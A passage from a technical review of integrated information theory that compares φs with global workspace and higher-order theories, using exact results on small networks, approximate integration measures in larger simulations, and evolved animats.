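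Marshall and colleagues analysed an eight-unit network that also shows how abruptly the boundary of a complex can form. Strong links joined five of the units in a loop, and weak links (weight 0.033) joined those five to the other three. As they added the five units to a candidate system one by one, the system's information about itself rose at each step. Its φs stayed low until the fifth unit closed the loop, because until then they could cut the inputs to the newest unit without severing a strong connection. The group of five then had a φs of 0.12. A single unit outside the loop, with a strong connection to itself, had a φs of 0.49, so φs alone does not favour larger complexes.

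### How weak the links must be

These examples show that a network with weak links between modules splits, but none of them strengthens those links step by step to find where the splitting stops. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* comes closest to a systematic sweep, varying the reliability of every link in small copying networks.

That paper gives an exact formula for one-way rings under the 2026 revision of φs and checks it for rings of two and three units at 101 levels of reliability, from 0.5 to 1. For two units that copy each other, φs rises to a maximum of 0.747 ibits at a reliability of 0.772, then falls to zero at perfect reliability because of the revision's penalty for certainty. Two units that each copy only themselves have a φs of zero as a pair at all 101 levels, because no link connects them, however reliably each copies itself.

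Larger rings need more reliable links to reach their highest φs. The best reliability is 0.884 for five units and 0.937 for ten. As the ring grows, the best reliability approaches 1 and the highest φs approaches one ibit. At a reliability of 0.75, a pair has 0.66 ibits, a ring of three has 0.49 and a ring of five has 0.28. Noise that a small module could tolerate may therefore be too much for a larger system.

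Albantakis and colleagues write that adding units to the 2023 ring would not change its φs, but according to the formula this is true only if the units are noiseless. At the noise level they used, and without the 2026 penalty, the formula gives 1.75 ibits for six units, close to the published figure, but 1.35 for twenty. With the penalty, the six-unit ring has only 0.16 ibits.

The earlier example of ten units in two modules of five gives a rough idea of how strongly modules must influence each other to form one complex, which a sweep of reliability does not show. The more a unit's reliability falls from 0.98 when noise replaces its inputs from the other module, the stronger the coupling. The ten units form one complex once the loss from separating the modules exceeds each module's own φs of about 0.88.

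| A unit's reliability without input from the other module | Loss from separating the modules (ibits) | Complexes under the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.12 | Two modules |
| 0.95 | 0.37 | Two modules |
| 0.93 | 0.62 | Two modules |
| 0.91 | 0.87 | Two modules |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | One system of ten units |

The switch comes just below 0.91. It doesn't require the modules to contribute equally to each unit's state. A small dependence on the other module is enough if all ten units have it, even though each unit would still be right nine times out of ten without any information from that module. Under the 2026 revision, the switch comes earlier, at about 0.97, because the revision caps each module's φs.

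These thresholds are specific to the example, and no single degree of modularity marks the point at which a system splits. They depend on the assumptions that the cause side agrees with the effect side and that strengthening the links between modules leaves each module's own φs unchanged. If units have a limited amount of input to distribute, as in the networks of Marshall and colleagues, stronger links between modules mean weaker links within them, and the switch would come sooner. With noisier units or fewer links, it could come later.

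### What a handful of small networks leaves open

IIT's developers chose most of these networks to illustrate a contrast clearly. The examples show that a modular network can split and that a specialised one can have a high Φ, but not how often either happens among all the networks that could be built from the same units. Estimating that would require a large random sample or a search. The 2004 and 2008 optimisations searched only for the highest value, and used measures that IIT no longer uses.

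The small size of the example networks is a more serious problem for the claim about Φ. When a network of six units splits into three pairs, each pair can have at most three distinctions, so a low Φ is inevitable. A module of a million neurons could have an enormous Φ even if it were separate from its neighbours. The small examples support the conclusion that weakly linked modules do not form one complex, but how much integrated information each module has depends on its size and internal wiring.

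Small networks are also a poor guide to how Φ grows with size. Computing their Φ can suggest which architectures to study, but only a proof can establish the growth. Mayeux puts the limit of exact evaluation at roughly a dozen units, and warns that architectures which diverge enormously at larger sizes may look almost the same below it. In Mayeux's ring, 41 of the 255 possible groups of units specify a distinction when there are eight units (about one in six), compared with 131 of 8,191 when there are 13 (one in 63). Extrapolating from the smaller ring might therefore lead someone to expect far more distinctions in the larger one.

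The results also depend on the state and the formula. Albantakis and colleagues analysed each six-unit network in only one state, and another state could give different distinctions or a different complex. The 2014 networks consist of deterministic gates, so the 2026 revision would give them all a φs of zero unless someone added noise. The lattice may well keep its advantage over the ring under the revision, but its published Φ of 6,747 was calculated with the 2023 version.

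Finally, the modules in the 2004, 2014 and 2023 examples are near copies of one another, with weak or sparse links between them. These results do not show what happens when modules with different jobs interact strongly through a shared channel, as in a workspace.

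## Exact results for networks with hubs, loops and monitors

In a workspace, the specialised parts connect through a shared core. Tononi built a small network of this shape in 2004 and found that it formed a single complex. Albantakis and colleagues published a network in 2023 in which five units connect through one shared unit, but it did not form a single complex.

### Two hubs with opposite results

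Tononi started with three groups of four elements, with each group fairly well integrated on its own. A "supramodal" group, representing brain areas not specific to one sense, had two-way connections with a "visual" group and an "auditory" group. The visual and auditory groups had no direct links to each other. All twelve elements formed one complex with a Φ of 61 bits, so parts that communicate only through a hub can belong to the same complex, at least under the 2004 measure.

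Tononi then deactivated the auditory group so deeply that its elements no longer responded to anything. The complex shrank by a third, to the other eight elements, but its Φ fell by only about 7%, to 57 bits. The drop in Φ was small because the 2004 measure depends on the weakest division, not on a total over all the elements. Tononi suggested that attention may work partly this way, by moving the border of the complex. What a person experiences would then change, while the amount of consciousness stayed nearly the same.

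A second model used two-way links to join two groups of eight elements, which represented the hemispheres of the brain. Here too, the two distinct groups formed a single complex, in this case of 72 bits. Cutting the links left two complexes of 61 bits each, only 11 bits less than the whole.

The hub in the 2023 network is only a single unit. Albantakis and colleagues connected six noisy units so that one of them, unit A, was a bottleneck that received inputs from the other five and sent outputs back to them. The network split into a pair, A and one neighbour, and four single units. Some larger sets had a positive φs, but the pair's was higher, so it excluded them. Exclusion allows A to belong to only one complex, so the other four units could not form a complex that included A, the unit through which they interacted.

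Albantakis and colleagues put the split down to redundancy combined with noise, both of which dilute the information that larger sets of units specify.

A star-shaped network without noise shows the effect of redundancy alone. Suppose several outer units each copy a hub, which turns on when an odd number of them are on. After one step the outer units all agree, so together they reveal only the hub's previous state, while the hub reveals only whether the number of active outer units was odd or even. Under the 2023 formula, each extra outer unit halves the star's φs. With two outer units, two past states could have led to the present one, and φs is 0.5 ibits. With five, there are 16 possible past states and φs is 0.06 ibits.

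The penalty disappears if the hub has one unit for each outer unit and the wiring ensures that every present state could have come from only one past state. Tononi's hub had as many elements as each of the groups it served, and its elements took continuous values, so it could pass on far more information than a single on-or-off unit could.

The measure also changed between the two studies. The 2004 Φ adds together the information that passes in each direction and doesn't penalise a state for having many possible causes. A one-way chain of four elements scored 10 bits, whereas its φs today would be zero, so the hub model's 61 bits can't be used to estimate its φs. The model's twelve elements did score higher than any smaller set, so under the 2004 measure the hub and its two modules would have passed today's exclusion test. Neither paper tested both kinds of hub under one version of the theory,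 so it's unclear how much of the contrast comes from the hub and how much from the measure.

### Input paths, output paths and loops

A workspace also needs connections to parts that stay unconscious. Tononi attached several kinds of pathway to a main complex of eight elements and calculated Φ for the complex alone and for the complex and pathways together.

| Addition to the main complex | Φ of the main complex (bits) | Φ of the larger set (bits) |
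|---|---|---|
| One element that sends signals to all eight | 61 | 10 |
| Three chains leading in | 61 | 10 |
| Three chains leading out | 61 | 10 |
| Three loops leading out and back in | 63 | 10 |

None of the additions joined the main complex, although they all exchanged signals with it. An input chain affects the complex only through the element where it enters. Even if the chain drives that element strongly, the chain and the complex together can integrate no more information than passes through it. The same limit applies to outputs. Tononi used this to explain why activity in the retina can determine what people see without being part of the experience.

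The element that sends signals to all eight elements of the complex is the most relevant to a workspace, because it broadcasts. It represented the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem that helps keep the cortex awake. Even with this element included, the set of nine scored only 10 bits, so broadcasting to every element of a complex is not enough to make a unit part of it.

The loops are a harder case because signals travel both ways between them and the main complex, as they do between the hub and its modules in the larger model. But each loop was a single chain, while each module in the hub model was a group of four elements that was already integrated before Tononi joined the modules. Together, the main complex and the loops had a Φ of 10 bits, the same as a chain alone, which suggests that the capacity of a single link set the limit. The loops raised the main complex's own Φ by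 2 bits because they gave its elements extra routes for affecting one another.

The current version of IIT leaves out one-way paths and loops for different reasons. A set that includes a one-way path has a φs of zero. A set that includes a loop can have a positive φs, as the six-unit ring does, but Albantakis and colleagues write that loops that start and end in a dense lattice typically stay outside the lattice's complex. Cutting across a loop does far less damage than cutting across the lattice.

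Tononi proposed that such loops carry out many of the unconscious processes that affect conscious experience and are affected by it, and cited Baars's 1988 book on the workspace for the idea. Practice might create new loops. A beginner attends to every detail of a task, and Tononi suggested that parts of the task later pass to circuits outside the main complex, which would explain why an expert works faster with less awareness. Workspace theory also treats its specialists as unconscious, so a system could satisfy both theories on this point if its core were highly integrated and its specialists were outside the complex.

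The theories still differ on what the core has to do. In workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. Oizumi and colleagues analysed a network of four units that copy one another. One unit had no direct connection to one of the others, so it could not affect that unit within a single time step. The four still formed a complex, even with every unit off. In IIT, a unit contributes to experience by affecting the structure of the complex, and its activity does not have to reach every other unit.

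### When part of a core excludes the rest

Two-way connections between all parts of a core do not ensure that the whole core is one complex. In the modified lattice of six units, Albantakis and colleagues found a φs of 0.27 ibits for a group of four and 0.15 for all six. They describe the six as slightly less irreducible, although the group of four has almost twice the φs.

Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the brain may be similar, with a dense lattice towards the back of the cortex as the main complex and many smaller complexes elsewhere. A workspace theorist would count any region that took part in the broadcast as part of the workspace, even if a denser neighbour had a higher φs.

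A designer who strengthens the core may unintentionally exclude the modules from the complex, because more connections within the core may raise its own φs above that of the core and modules together. The margin was small in the 2004 hub model, where the twelve elements scored 61 bits and the supramodal and visual groups scored 57 without the auditory group. If those two groups score about the same when the auditory group is working, modestly strengthening the links between them could have excluded the auditory group.

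### Monitors that only read

The simplest higher-order monitor receives signals from a first-order system and sends none back.

Oizumi and colleagues analysed this kind of connection using two groups of three units. When signals ran in only one direction between the groups, the six units together had a Φ of zero, whichever group sent them. They compared the receiving group to an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings but cannot give feedback, and so is not an integral part of the board.

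Applying this result to higher-order monitors is a one-step inference, because Oizumi and colleagues were not modelling them. A monitor that only reads the first-order system has a one-way connection to it, so φs for the two together is zero, however detailed the monitor's representation is. This holds under every version of IIT since 2014, but the 2004 measure would have given the combination a positive score.

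The two theories then disagree about what removing the monitor would do. On a higher-order theory, the first-order state would become unconscious. On IIT, the first-order system's experience would not change, because the system has the same φs and the same structure with or without a monitor that only reads from it.

The monitor might also be separately conscious. If its units affect one another in both directions, they can form their own complex. Oizumi and colleagues call small complexes that exist alongside a person's main one "paraconscious", and suggest that experiments that collect two reports at once might reveal them. According to IIT, a system with an elaborate monitor of this kind would contain two subjects, and neither would be the single subject that the higher-order theory describes.

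### Monitors that also send signals back

A monitor that also adjusts the unit it monitors can belong to the same complex as that unit. The smallest example is a light detector that Oizumi and colleagues designed to show how little IIT requires for consciousness. It has two units, a detector and a predictor. The predictor copies the detector's last state, and its feedback makes the detector more sensitive to light. Together they form a complex with a Φ of 1 on the 2014 measure. A higher-order theorist would probably not call the predictor a real monitor, but it records another unit's state and acts on that unit.

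The detector also shows that feedback can contribute to integration at one moment and not at the next. It has three inputs, two external lights and the predictor, and it turns on when at least two of them are on. If exactly one light is on, the predictor determines whether the detector turns on. If both lights are on or both are off, the predictor has no effect, so the pair is not integrated at that moment, although its wiring is the same. A monitor that can influence the first-order system only in special circumstances, such as when a signal is ambiguous, would join the complex only then.

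φs also depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose a monitor copies a first-order unit with reliability 0.98, the first-order unit copies the monitor with reliability q, and both are on. The weakest cut removes the feedback, and φs under the 2023 formula is 0.98q × log₂(2q). The 2026 revision caps this value at −log₂(0.98q).

| Reliability of the feedback (q) | φs, 2023 formula (ibits) | φs, 2026 revision (ibits) |
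|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no influence) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Accurate reading by the monitor can't make up for weak feedback from it, because the weaker direction determines φs. In this example, the pair is a complex whenever q is above 0.5, because neither unit acts on itself and so neither has any φs alone. A realistic first-order system would already be integrated without its monitor, so the two would form a complex together only if adding the monitor raised φs further.

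Marshall and colleagues designed one of their four-unit networks to illustrate fault lines, but it can also serve as a test of a monitor with feedback, because its loosely tied fourth unit is placed much like one. That unit takes 60% of its input from the other three units and supplies 20% of the input to each of them. The network's φs of 0.063 is 10% of the information that the four units specify as a whole, compared with 48% in the network without a fault line.

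The four units do not form a complex. The same formula gives a φs of at least 0.09 for the first three units, and the fourth unit alone has at least 0.15 because it acts strongly on itself. So a monitor can supply a fifth of the input to each unit it watches and still not be part of the same complex.

Other exact results agree with this. In the eight-unit network of Marshall and colleagues, adding any of the three outer units to the cluster of five created a new fault line and lowered φs. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with two-way connections between a group of three units and a pair. The five units together were integrated, but the group of three had a higher Φ, so the pair formed a separate minor complex.

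Whether IIT counts the monitor as part of the conscious system depends on how much the monitor changes the first-order units it monitors, compared with how much those units change one another. Higher-order theories specify what the monitor represents but do not mention this property. A monitor that estimates only how reliable a signal is could therefore join the complex if it strongly adjusts the first-order units, and one that copies the full content could fail to join if it adjusts them only slightly.

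### The smallest workspace

How small a workspace can be is a separate question from how integrated it is. Albantakis, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, suggested that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the functional criteria of workspace theory. This is a case of the small-network argument, which holds that if a handful of neurons can do everything a theory requires for consciousness, the theory's supporters must either accept that the handful is conscious or name a further requirement.

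Workspace theorists generally resist the first option. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux had already written in 1998 that their simulation did not fully describe a conscious workspace. Naccache (2020), who has worked on the neuronal version of the theory since 2001, replied to Doerig and colleagues by proposing how it can answer the argument. Albantakis objects to any added requirement, such as a minimum size, whose only purpose is to avoid an awkward conclusion. IIT's supporters take the other option and accept that very small systems, such as the light detector, are minimally conscious. Many critics regard this implication as a reason to reject IIT.

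Albantakis compares the toy models of the two theories and finds that they serve different purposes. IIT's models typically have three to six on-or-off units with fully specified rules, so their φs can be calculated. Researchers built workspace models mostly to reproduce observations such as ignition or the attentional blink, not to find the minimum that consciousness requires. The comparison gives no φs for the minimal workspace, and the description of its wiring is not specific enough to determine one.

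If the wiring is filled in so that one peripheral neuron only sends signals to the core and the other only receives signals from it, neither can belong to a complex with the core. The recurrent core can still be a complex without them.

One version with two-way links is simple enough to work out by hand. The core is two neurons, each linked to its own peripheral neuron. Each core neuron turns on when exactly one of its two neighbours is on, either the other core neuron or its peripheral neuron. Each peripheral neuron copies its core neighbour. A signal can then travel from one peripheral neuron to the other through the core in three steps. If every neuron follows its rule without error, the four together have a φs of 1 ibit under the 2023 formula, while the two core neurons alone have 2 ibits. The four are therefore not a complex, even though both peripheral neurons exchange signals with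 the core.

Each peripheral neuron and its core neighbour also have a φs of 2 as a pair, because they too copy each other once the rest of the network is held fixed, so the calculation does not single out the core as the conscious part. A larger or more specialised core might break this tie. These rules are only one choice among many and leave out the competition for access that a full workspace has. Under the 2026 revision, all of these sets would score zero unless the neurons were noisy.

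The example raises a problem Albantakis describes for workspace theory. If a large workspace contains a smaller one that also meets the criteria, the theory has no rule for deciding whether one or both are conscious. IIT's exclusion rule is meant to settle such cases, and it can do so even when the answer is inconvenient for a designer, as in the lattice where four units exclude the other two. A workspace theorist who adopted that rule would also need a quantity to apply it to, and φs may be highest for a different set of units from the one that broadcasts.

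## Larger simulated networks and approximate measures

Nobody can calculate φs exactly for a network large enough to function as a global workspace, so researchers who simulate larger networks calculate other quantities. Most of these share IIT's idea that a whole can carry information that its parts separately do not. But they start from recorded activity and apply no exclusion rule. Whether modularity raises or lowers the score depends heavily on which quantity the researcher picks.

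### From interventions to recordings

The first obstacle to an exact calculation is the table of probabilities that IIT starts from, which needs an entry for each state of the network. A network of 100 on-or-off units has about 10^30 states. Toker and Sommer (2016) point out in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* that nobody could obtain this table for a real brain. In a simulation the rules are known, but the table is still too large to use.

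The second obstacle is the number of ways to divide the system. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, count 4,140 ways to divide eight nodes into parts and more than 4.2 million for twelve. Allowing only divisions into two parts reduces the number, but 30 nodes can still be divided in over 536 million ways.

Approximate measures avoid the first obstacle because they use recordings of the network's undisturbed activity. The analyst first estimates time-delayed mutual information, which is how much the network's state at one moment reduces uncertainty about its state a little later. Most of the measures then quantify how much of this information depends on interactions between the parts.

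Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, say the resulting measure captures dynamics rather than mechanism. It reflects which states tend to precede the present one, whereas IIT considers every state the system could have been in. Besides being convenient, the change avoids a problem with brain signals and many simulated ones, which vary continuously. An unbounded continuous variable has no unique distribution that treats all its values as equally likely.

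The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose two units copy each other without error and both are on, so they stay on forever. Under the 2023 formula they have the highest φs possible for two units, because switching either one off would change the other. A recording shows two constant signals, which leave no uncertainty to reduce, so the time-delayed mutual information is zero. The opposite error is also possible, because some measures count correlated activity as integration even when two units never affect each other and the correlation comes from shared outside noise.

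### Neural complexity

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman introduced neural complexity in 1994, ten years before IIT. It is low when all units act independently and low when they all do the same thing. It peaks in between, when the units behave differently but still share information. Shanahan (2008), in *On the Dynamical Complexity of Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons*, gives a simple estimate of it, taken from a later paper by the same three researchers:

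C = Σ MI(unit; all other units) − [ Σ H(unit) − H(whole) ]

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state in bits, and MI is the mutual information between two things at the same moment. The first sum adds up the information each unit shares with the rest. The bracketed term is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole. It is large when many units duplicate one another.

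Four units that are each on half of the time are enough to see how the formula works.

| Behaviour of the four units | C (bits) |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0 |
| All four always in the same state | 1 |
| Two independent pairs, with identical states within each pair | 2 |
| Every pattern with an even number of units on, all equally likely | 3 |

If nothing connects the two independent pairs, φs for the four units is zero, yet their neural complexity is twice that of the group that moves together. The formula for neural complexity adds the scores of independent parts because it doesn't involve finding the weakest cut. Tononi's 2004 version of Φ is measured across that cut, which is a large part of what separates integrated information from the earlier idea of complexity.

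### Six measures on the same networks

Several later measures of integrated information can be estimated from recordings. Mediano and colleagues calculated five of them on the same small networks, along with causal density, an older measure of directed influence. In these networks, each node's next value is a weighted sum of its inputs' present values plus random noise. To compare the measures' definitions and not their methods of searching for a division, they considered only divisions into two equal halves and took the lowest score among them.

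The first test used two nodes that influence each other and receive increasingly similar noise. When the noise is nearly identical, each node is almost a copy of the other, and a good measure should approach zero. The table lists the results, along with the network that ranked first in a second test.

| Measure | What it computes | Effect of increasingly similar noise | Top network of eight nodes |
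|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information lost when each part predicts only itself | Falls below zero | One-way ring |
| Stochastic interaction (Φ~) | Uncertainty about the past gained by splitting | Rises without limit | Optimised network |
| Integrated synergy (ψ) | Predictive information that no part provides alone | Falls to zero | One-way ring |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Information lost by a decoder that ignores links between parts | Falls to zero | One-way ring |
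| Geometric ΦG | Distance to the closest model without links between parts | No change | One-way ring |
| Causal density | Average influence of one part on another, given all the rest | Falls to zero | Optimised network |

The second test ranked six eight-node networks: a fully connected network, two that earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ, a two-way ring, the same ring with two long-range shortcuts, and a one-way ring. The fully connected network came last on all six measures, which fits the exact results for dense networks of identical units. The one-way ring came first or second on all six. In the exact results, one-way rings had a fairly high φs but a very low Φ, so if these measures track anything in IIT 4.0, it is closer to φs than to Φ.

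The ring with shortcuts is a small-world network, which combines tightly connected neighbourhoods with short routes between distant nodes. It came fourth or fifth on every measure, although many neuroscientists expect such wiring to support complex activity. Six networks are too few to show whether it does, and none of them consisted of modules.

Mediano and colleagues also generated random networks, keeping the overall strength of coupling fixed, so that adding connections made each one weaker. Every measure except ΦG was highest at an intermediate density. They concluded from all the tests that ψ, Φ* and causal density respond to a mix of segregation and integration. Φ~ mostly followed the correlation in the noise, ΦG mostly followed the strength of coupling, and whole-minus-sum Φ behaved erratically. Because the measures disagreed so much on simple linear networks, they warned against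 treating any of them as an approximation to the Φ of IIT.

### Finding the weakest cut in a large network

Toker and Sommer dealt with the second obstacle, the number of possible cuts, by using correlations between nodes to choose which cuts to test. Their method calculates how strongly each pair of nodes is correlated, then discards the weaker correlations at a series of thresholds. At each threshold, spectral clustering splits the remaining network into two groups of similar size with little connecting them. The method then calculates ΦG across each split, scaled to avoid favouring very uneven splits, and keeps the split with the lowest value. The number of splits to test does not grow with the size of the network.

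This method gave exactly the same answer as trying every division into two in 95 of 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 nodes. Networks of 50 to 300 nodes are too large to check that way, so Toker and Sommer severed each one in half and tested whether the method could find the cut. The score was always close to that of the true cut. The location of the split was close in 39 of 40 networks with 100 nodes but only 10 of 40 with 300, so the score is more trustworthy than the location in the largest networks. The method did less well on real recordings from sets of 14 electrodes in two macaques' brains, where it found the exact weakest cut in 113 of 224 cases, although the errors in the score were tiny.

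They then used the method to test whether modularity limits integration. They started with 100 oscillators in a ring, each linked to its nearest neighbours, and replaced a growing share of those links with random ones. Across 950 networks, ΦG fell as modularity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90. ΦG rose with global efficiency, which is high when any node can reach any other in a few steps, with a correlation of 0.91.

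This is the best evidence from larger networks that modularity lowers integrated information, but random rewiring lowers modularity and raises efficiency together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The most modular networks were also rings with no built-in modules. A ring of neighbours scores high on the standard index of modularity because one can cut it into arcs with few links between them. The low ΦG in these networks may therefore be due to long distances, as in the exclusive-or grid, as much as to boundaries.

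Toker and Sommer found the highest scores in networks with a lot of random rewiring, but a simulation on realistic wiring seems to give the opposite result. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The Global Dynamical Complexity of the Human Brain Network*, simulated activity on a map of the connections among 998 regions of the human cortex and compared it with a randomly rewired version. The brain's wiring scored higher at every coupling strength they allowed.

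The choice of cut could explain much of the difference. Arsiwalla and Verschure used stochastic interaction and divided the network into its 998 single nodes, which avoids a search over possible divisions. They note that this division gives the largest value of any, so the result is an upper limit. It also counts every interaction inside a module as integration of the whole network. Two disconnected copies of the same module would therefore score twice as much as one, although the weakest cut, which separates the copies, loses no information.

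### Spiking neurons in clusters

Shanahan built modular networks, each with 800 excitatory neurons in eight clusters of 100, plus 200 inhibitory neurons. Every excitatory neuron began with 16 connections to others in its own cluster, and each of these connections had a probability p of being rewired to a neuron in another cluster. Shanahan ran 500 such networks with p between 0 and 0.15, starting each with a single spike.

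The measure was the original form of causal density. One cluster counts as influencing a second if its past activity improves predictions of the second's activity beyond what all the other clusters provide. Causal density is the share of the 56 possible influences among the eight clusters that are statistically significant. It peaked at around 0.38, or about 21 influences, when p was near 0.05. At that point, only about 80 of a cluster's 1,600 outgoing excitatory connections led to other clusters.

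With fewer links than this, the clusters had little effect on one another, and below p = 0.01 activity usually died out within the simulated minute. With more links, the clusters began to fire in step, at about four cycles per second. Each cluster's activity then predicted that of all the others equally well, so no cluster added predictive information beyond what the rest provided, and causal density fell.

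In the same runs, neural complexity stayed low until the clusters began to synchronise, just as causal density was declining. Neural complexity compares activity at the same moment, but clusters take time to influence each other. *Modularity produces small-world networks with dynamical time-scale separation* (2008) identifies this delay as a general feature of modular networks, in which processes are fast within modules and slow between them. A measure with no time lag, or too short a lag, may therefore miss a modular network's integration.

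The peak in causal density is evidence that sparse links can support rich interaction between modules, at least in this model. Shanahan notes that the neurons were so excitable that one spike usually set off a whole cluster. Very few links were therefore enough, much as a single wire into an exclusive-or unit can be.

Mediano, Farah and Shanahan (2016), in *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, found a similar peak in modular networks of simpler oscillators. Integrated information peaked together with metastability, the tendency of a network to keep moving between different patterns of partial synchrony. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) studies the same kind of network, with eight communities of 32 oscillators coupled strongly within communities and weakly between them. Its dynamics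 depend on a delay in how the oscillators respond to one another. Such a peak shows that a modular network's integration varies with its dynamics, but not how modular wiring compares with any other kind.

### The connective core

In Shanahan's 2008 networks, any cluster could link directly to any other. A workspace needs a more centralised structure, and *Knotty-Centrality* (Shanahan and Wildie, 2012) defines a measure for detecting one. The measure multiplies the density of connections within a group of nodes by the group's share of the network's shortest routes. The group with the highest product is the connective core, which the paper calls the "knotty centre".

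They generated networks of eight modules with 32 nodes each, using random links between modules as in the 2008 simulations. These networks had no more of a core than randomly wired networks with the same number of connections per node. A clear core appeared when they routed all connections between modules through one central module, even though its nodes had no more connections than the others. Random links between modules therefore do not automatically produce a workspace-like centre, and the peak in causal density at p = 0.05 occurred in modular networks without one.

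Shanahan and Wildie also found cores in maps of cat and human cortex, and suggested that a core could be both where contents compete and where the winner is broadcast from. They measured only wiring, so this remains a hypothesis. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* gives it some support. When activity was simulated on the human wiring map, the areas that ignited were exactly those in the network's most strongly connected core. But *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* cautions that such cores may be by-products of simpler features, namely modules and highly connected hubs. If so, finding a core in a brain is weak evidence that the core evolved to broadcast.

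None of these studies calculated integrated information for the core and its modules together, so they do not show whether the core would form a complex with the modules or exclude them.

### Scores without an exclusion rule

IIT also requires checking whether any part of these networks has a higher score than the whole, which none of the simulations above does. Approximate measures might therefore give high scores to moderately modular networks that would count as several complexes under IIT.

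The results support this expectation only for some measures. Neural complexity, causal density and stochastic interaction across single nodes all add or average contributions from the whole network, so a weak boundary between modules need not lower them much. By contrast, ΦG across the weakest cut fell steadily with modularity in Toker and Sommer's networks, as φs for the whole would be expected to do. Their method has no exclusion rule either, so the missing rule is not the main reason the other measures don't support the expectation.

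The rule matters for interpreting a score above zero. In the earlier example of two modules of five units, the ten units became a single complex only when the loss from separating the modules passed each module's own φs. An approximate measure of the whole network would rise smoothly through that point and not show the change. Detecting it requires computing the same measure for each module separately. This was impossible with Shanahan's data after the first step of the analysis, which averaged each cluster's firing into one signal and so removed all detail within the cluster.

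A high ψ, for example, indicates that at the chosen time lag, the parts together predict the network's next activity better than any part does alone. That is a good reason to look for a large complex in the wiring, though the complex may be only a subset of the network. High causal density is weaker evidence of integration, because the influence it measures may run in only one direction. A feed-forward chain has a positive causal density but a φs of zero. Low scores are ambiguous too, since a strongly integrated system may stay in one state, like the two units that keep each other on.

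### A workspace built from Hopfield networks

Tavares (2026), in *Mind and Consciousness II*, brings the two theories together most directly by defining a Φ for a simulated workspace. The modules and the workspace are all Hopfield networks, which store patterns and tend to settle into the stored pattern closest to their current state, though random noise sometimes moves them out of that pattern. The modules compete, and the winners push the workspace towards one of its stored patterns. The workspace's feedback then steers the modules towards states consistent with that pattern. Ignition occurs when the workspace matches a stored pattern closely enough for a minimum time. The suggested threshold is 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, and the minimum time could be, for example, five to ten steps.

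Tavares builds Φ from transfer entropy, which measures how much one part's present state helps to predict another part's next state:

TE(modules → workspace) = H(workspace next | workspace now) − H(workspace next | workspace now, modules now)

A reversed version measures how much information the modules' present state carries about the workspace's previous state. Φ is the sum of the two quantities, each taken in both directions. In the general definition, Tavares weakens the links across each possible cut and looks for the cut that tolerates the most weakening. For the workspace model, he skips this search and assumes that the weakest cut separates all the modules from the workspace.

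Tavares's central hypothesis is that Φ rises sharply at ignition. Tavares proposes to test this by running long simulations and calculating Φ in a moving time window, but reports no simulated values. The only numbers come from a worked example with two on-or-off parts. It gives a transfer entropy of 0.019 bits in one direction, assumes 0.015 in the other, and leaves the final Φ blank. The counts used to calculate the 0.019 add up to 1,010, although the series has only 1,000 steps, so even that figure is only an illustration.

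The test would be hard to run because the method estimates probabilities by counting how often each combination of states occurs. With only 20 units in the modules and 10 in the workspace, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. The result might also contradict the hypothesis, because transfer entropy into the workspace can't exceed the uncertainty about the workspace's next state, which is very low while the workspace holds a stored pattern. This Φ could therefore peak briefly while the workspace switches patterns, then drop and stay low until ignition ends. φs under the 2023 formula need not drop, because it also depends on how the workspace would respond in other states.

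Tavares's Φ also differs from IIT's in adding the two directions together. If the modules drove the workspace and received nothing back, Tavares's Φ would be positive, while φs would be zero. Tavares argues that the assumed cut is likely to be the weakest when the modules are tightly connected internally and only weakly coupled to the workspace. But under those conditions, exclusion would usually make the modules and the workspace separate complexes, so a network that suited this shortcut would be a poor candidate for a single conscious system under IIT.

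## Simulated evolution of integrated and modular networks

Researchers either designed the networks discussed so far, generated them at random or optimised them for Φ. Simulated evolution instead selects networks for how well they perform a task, so integration and modularity can appear only as side effects. Two lines of experiments seem to give opposite results. In one, Φ tends to rise as networks adapt to their task, while in the other, networks evolve modules once selection penalises connections.

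### Animats in a maze

An animat is a simulated agent with a small network for a brain. Sensors detect its surroundings, motors move it, and hidden units can store information. A genome, a string of numbers, encodes the network's wiring and the logic of its units. The experimenter scores every animat on a task and fills the next generation with mutated copies of the genomes, copying those that scored well more often. After tens of thousands of generations, the experimenter picks a survivor and traces its ancestors back to the first generation. Measuring Φ along this line of descent shows how integration changed as the animats adapted.

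*Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes animats that evolved in a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. The animats had 12 on-or-off units: six sensors, two motors and four hidden units. In each doorway, a sensor indicated whether the next door was to the right. The signal vanished when the animat moved on, so the animat needed at least one bit of memory to use it. Edlund and colleagues ran the evolution 64 times, with 300 animats and 50,000 generations in each run.

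Across the 64 runs, final fitness and Φ had a rank correlation of 0.94. The information that the sensors carried about the motors' next state correlated less strongly with fitness, at 0.63. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a controller written by hand.

This Φ was a variant of the 2008 measure, averaged over the states the animats passed through. It could be positive for one-way connections. The main complexes usually consisted of sensors and motors, but under later versions of IIT, a sensor that receives nothing from the rest of the brain can't belong to a complex. The best animat's central navigation circuit was feed-forward, except for units that stored their own state. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence about φs.

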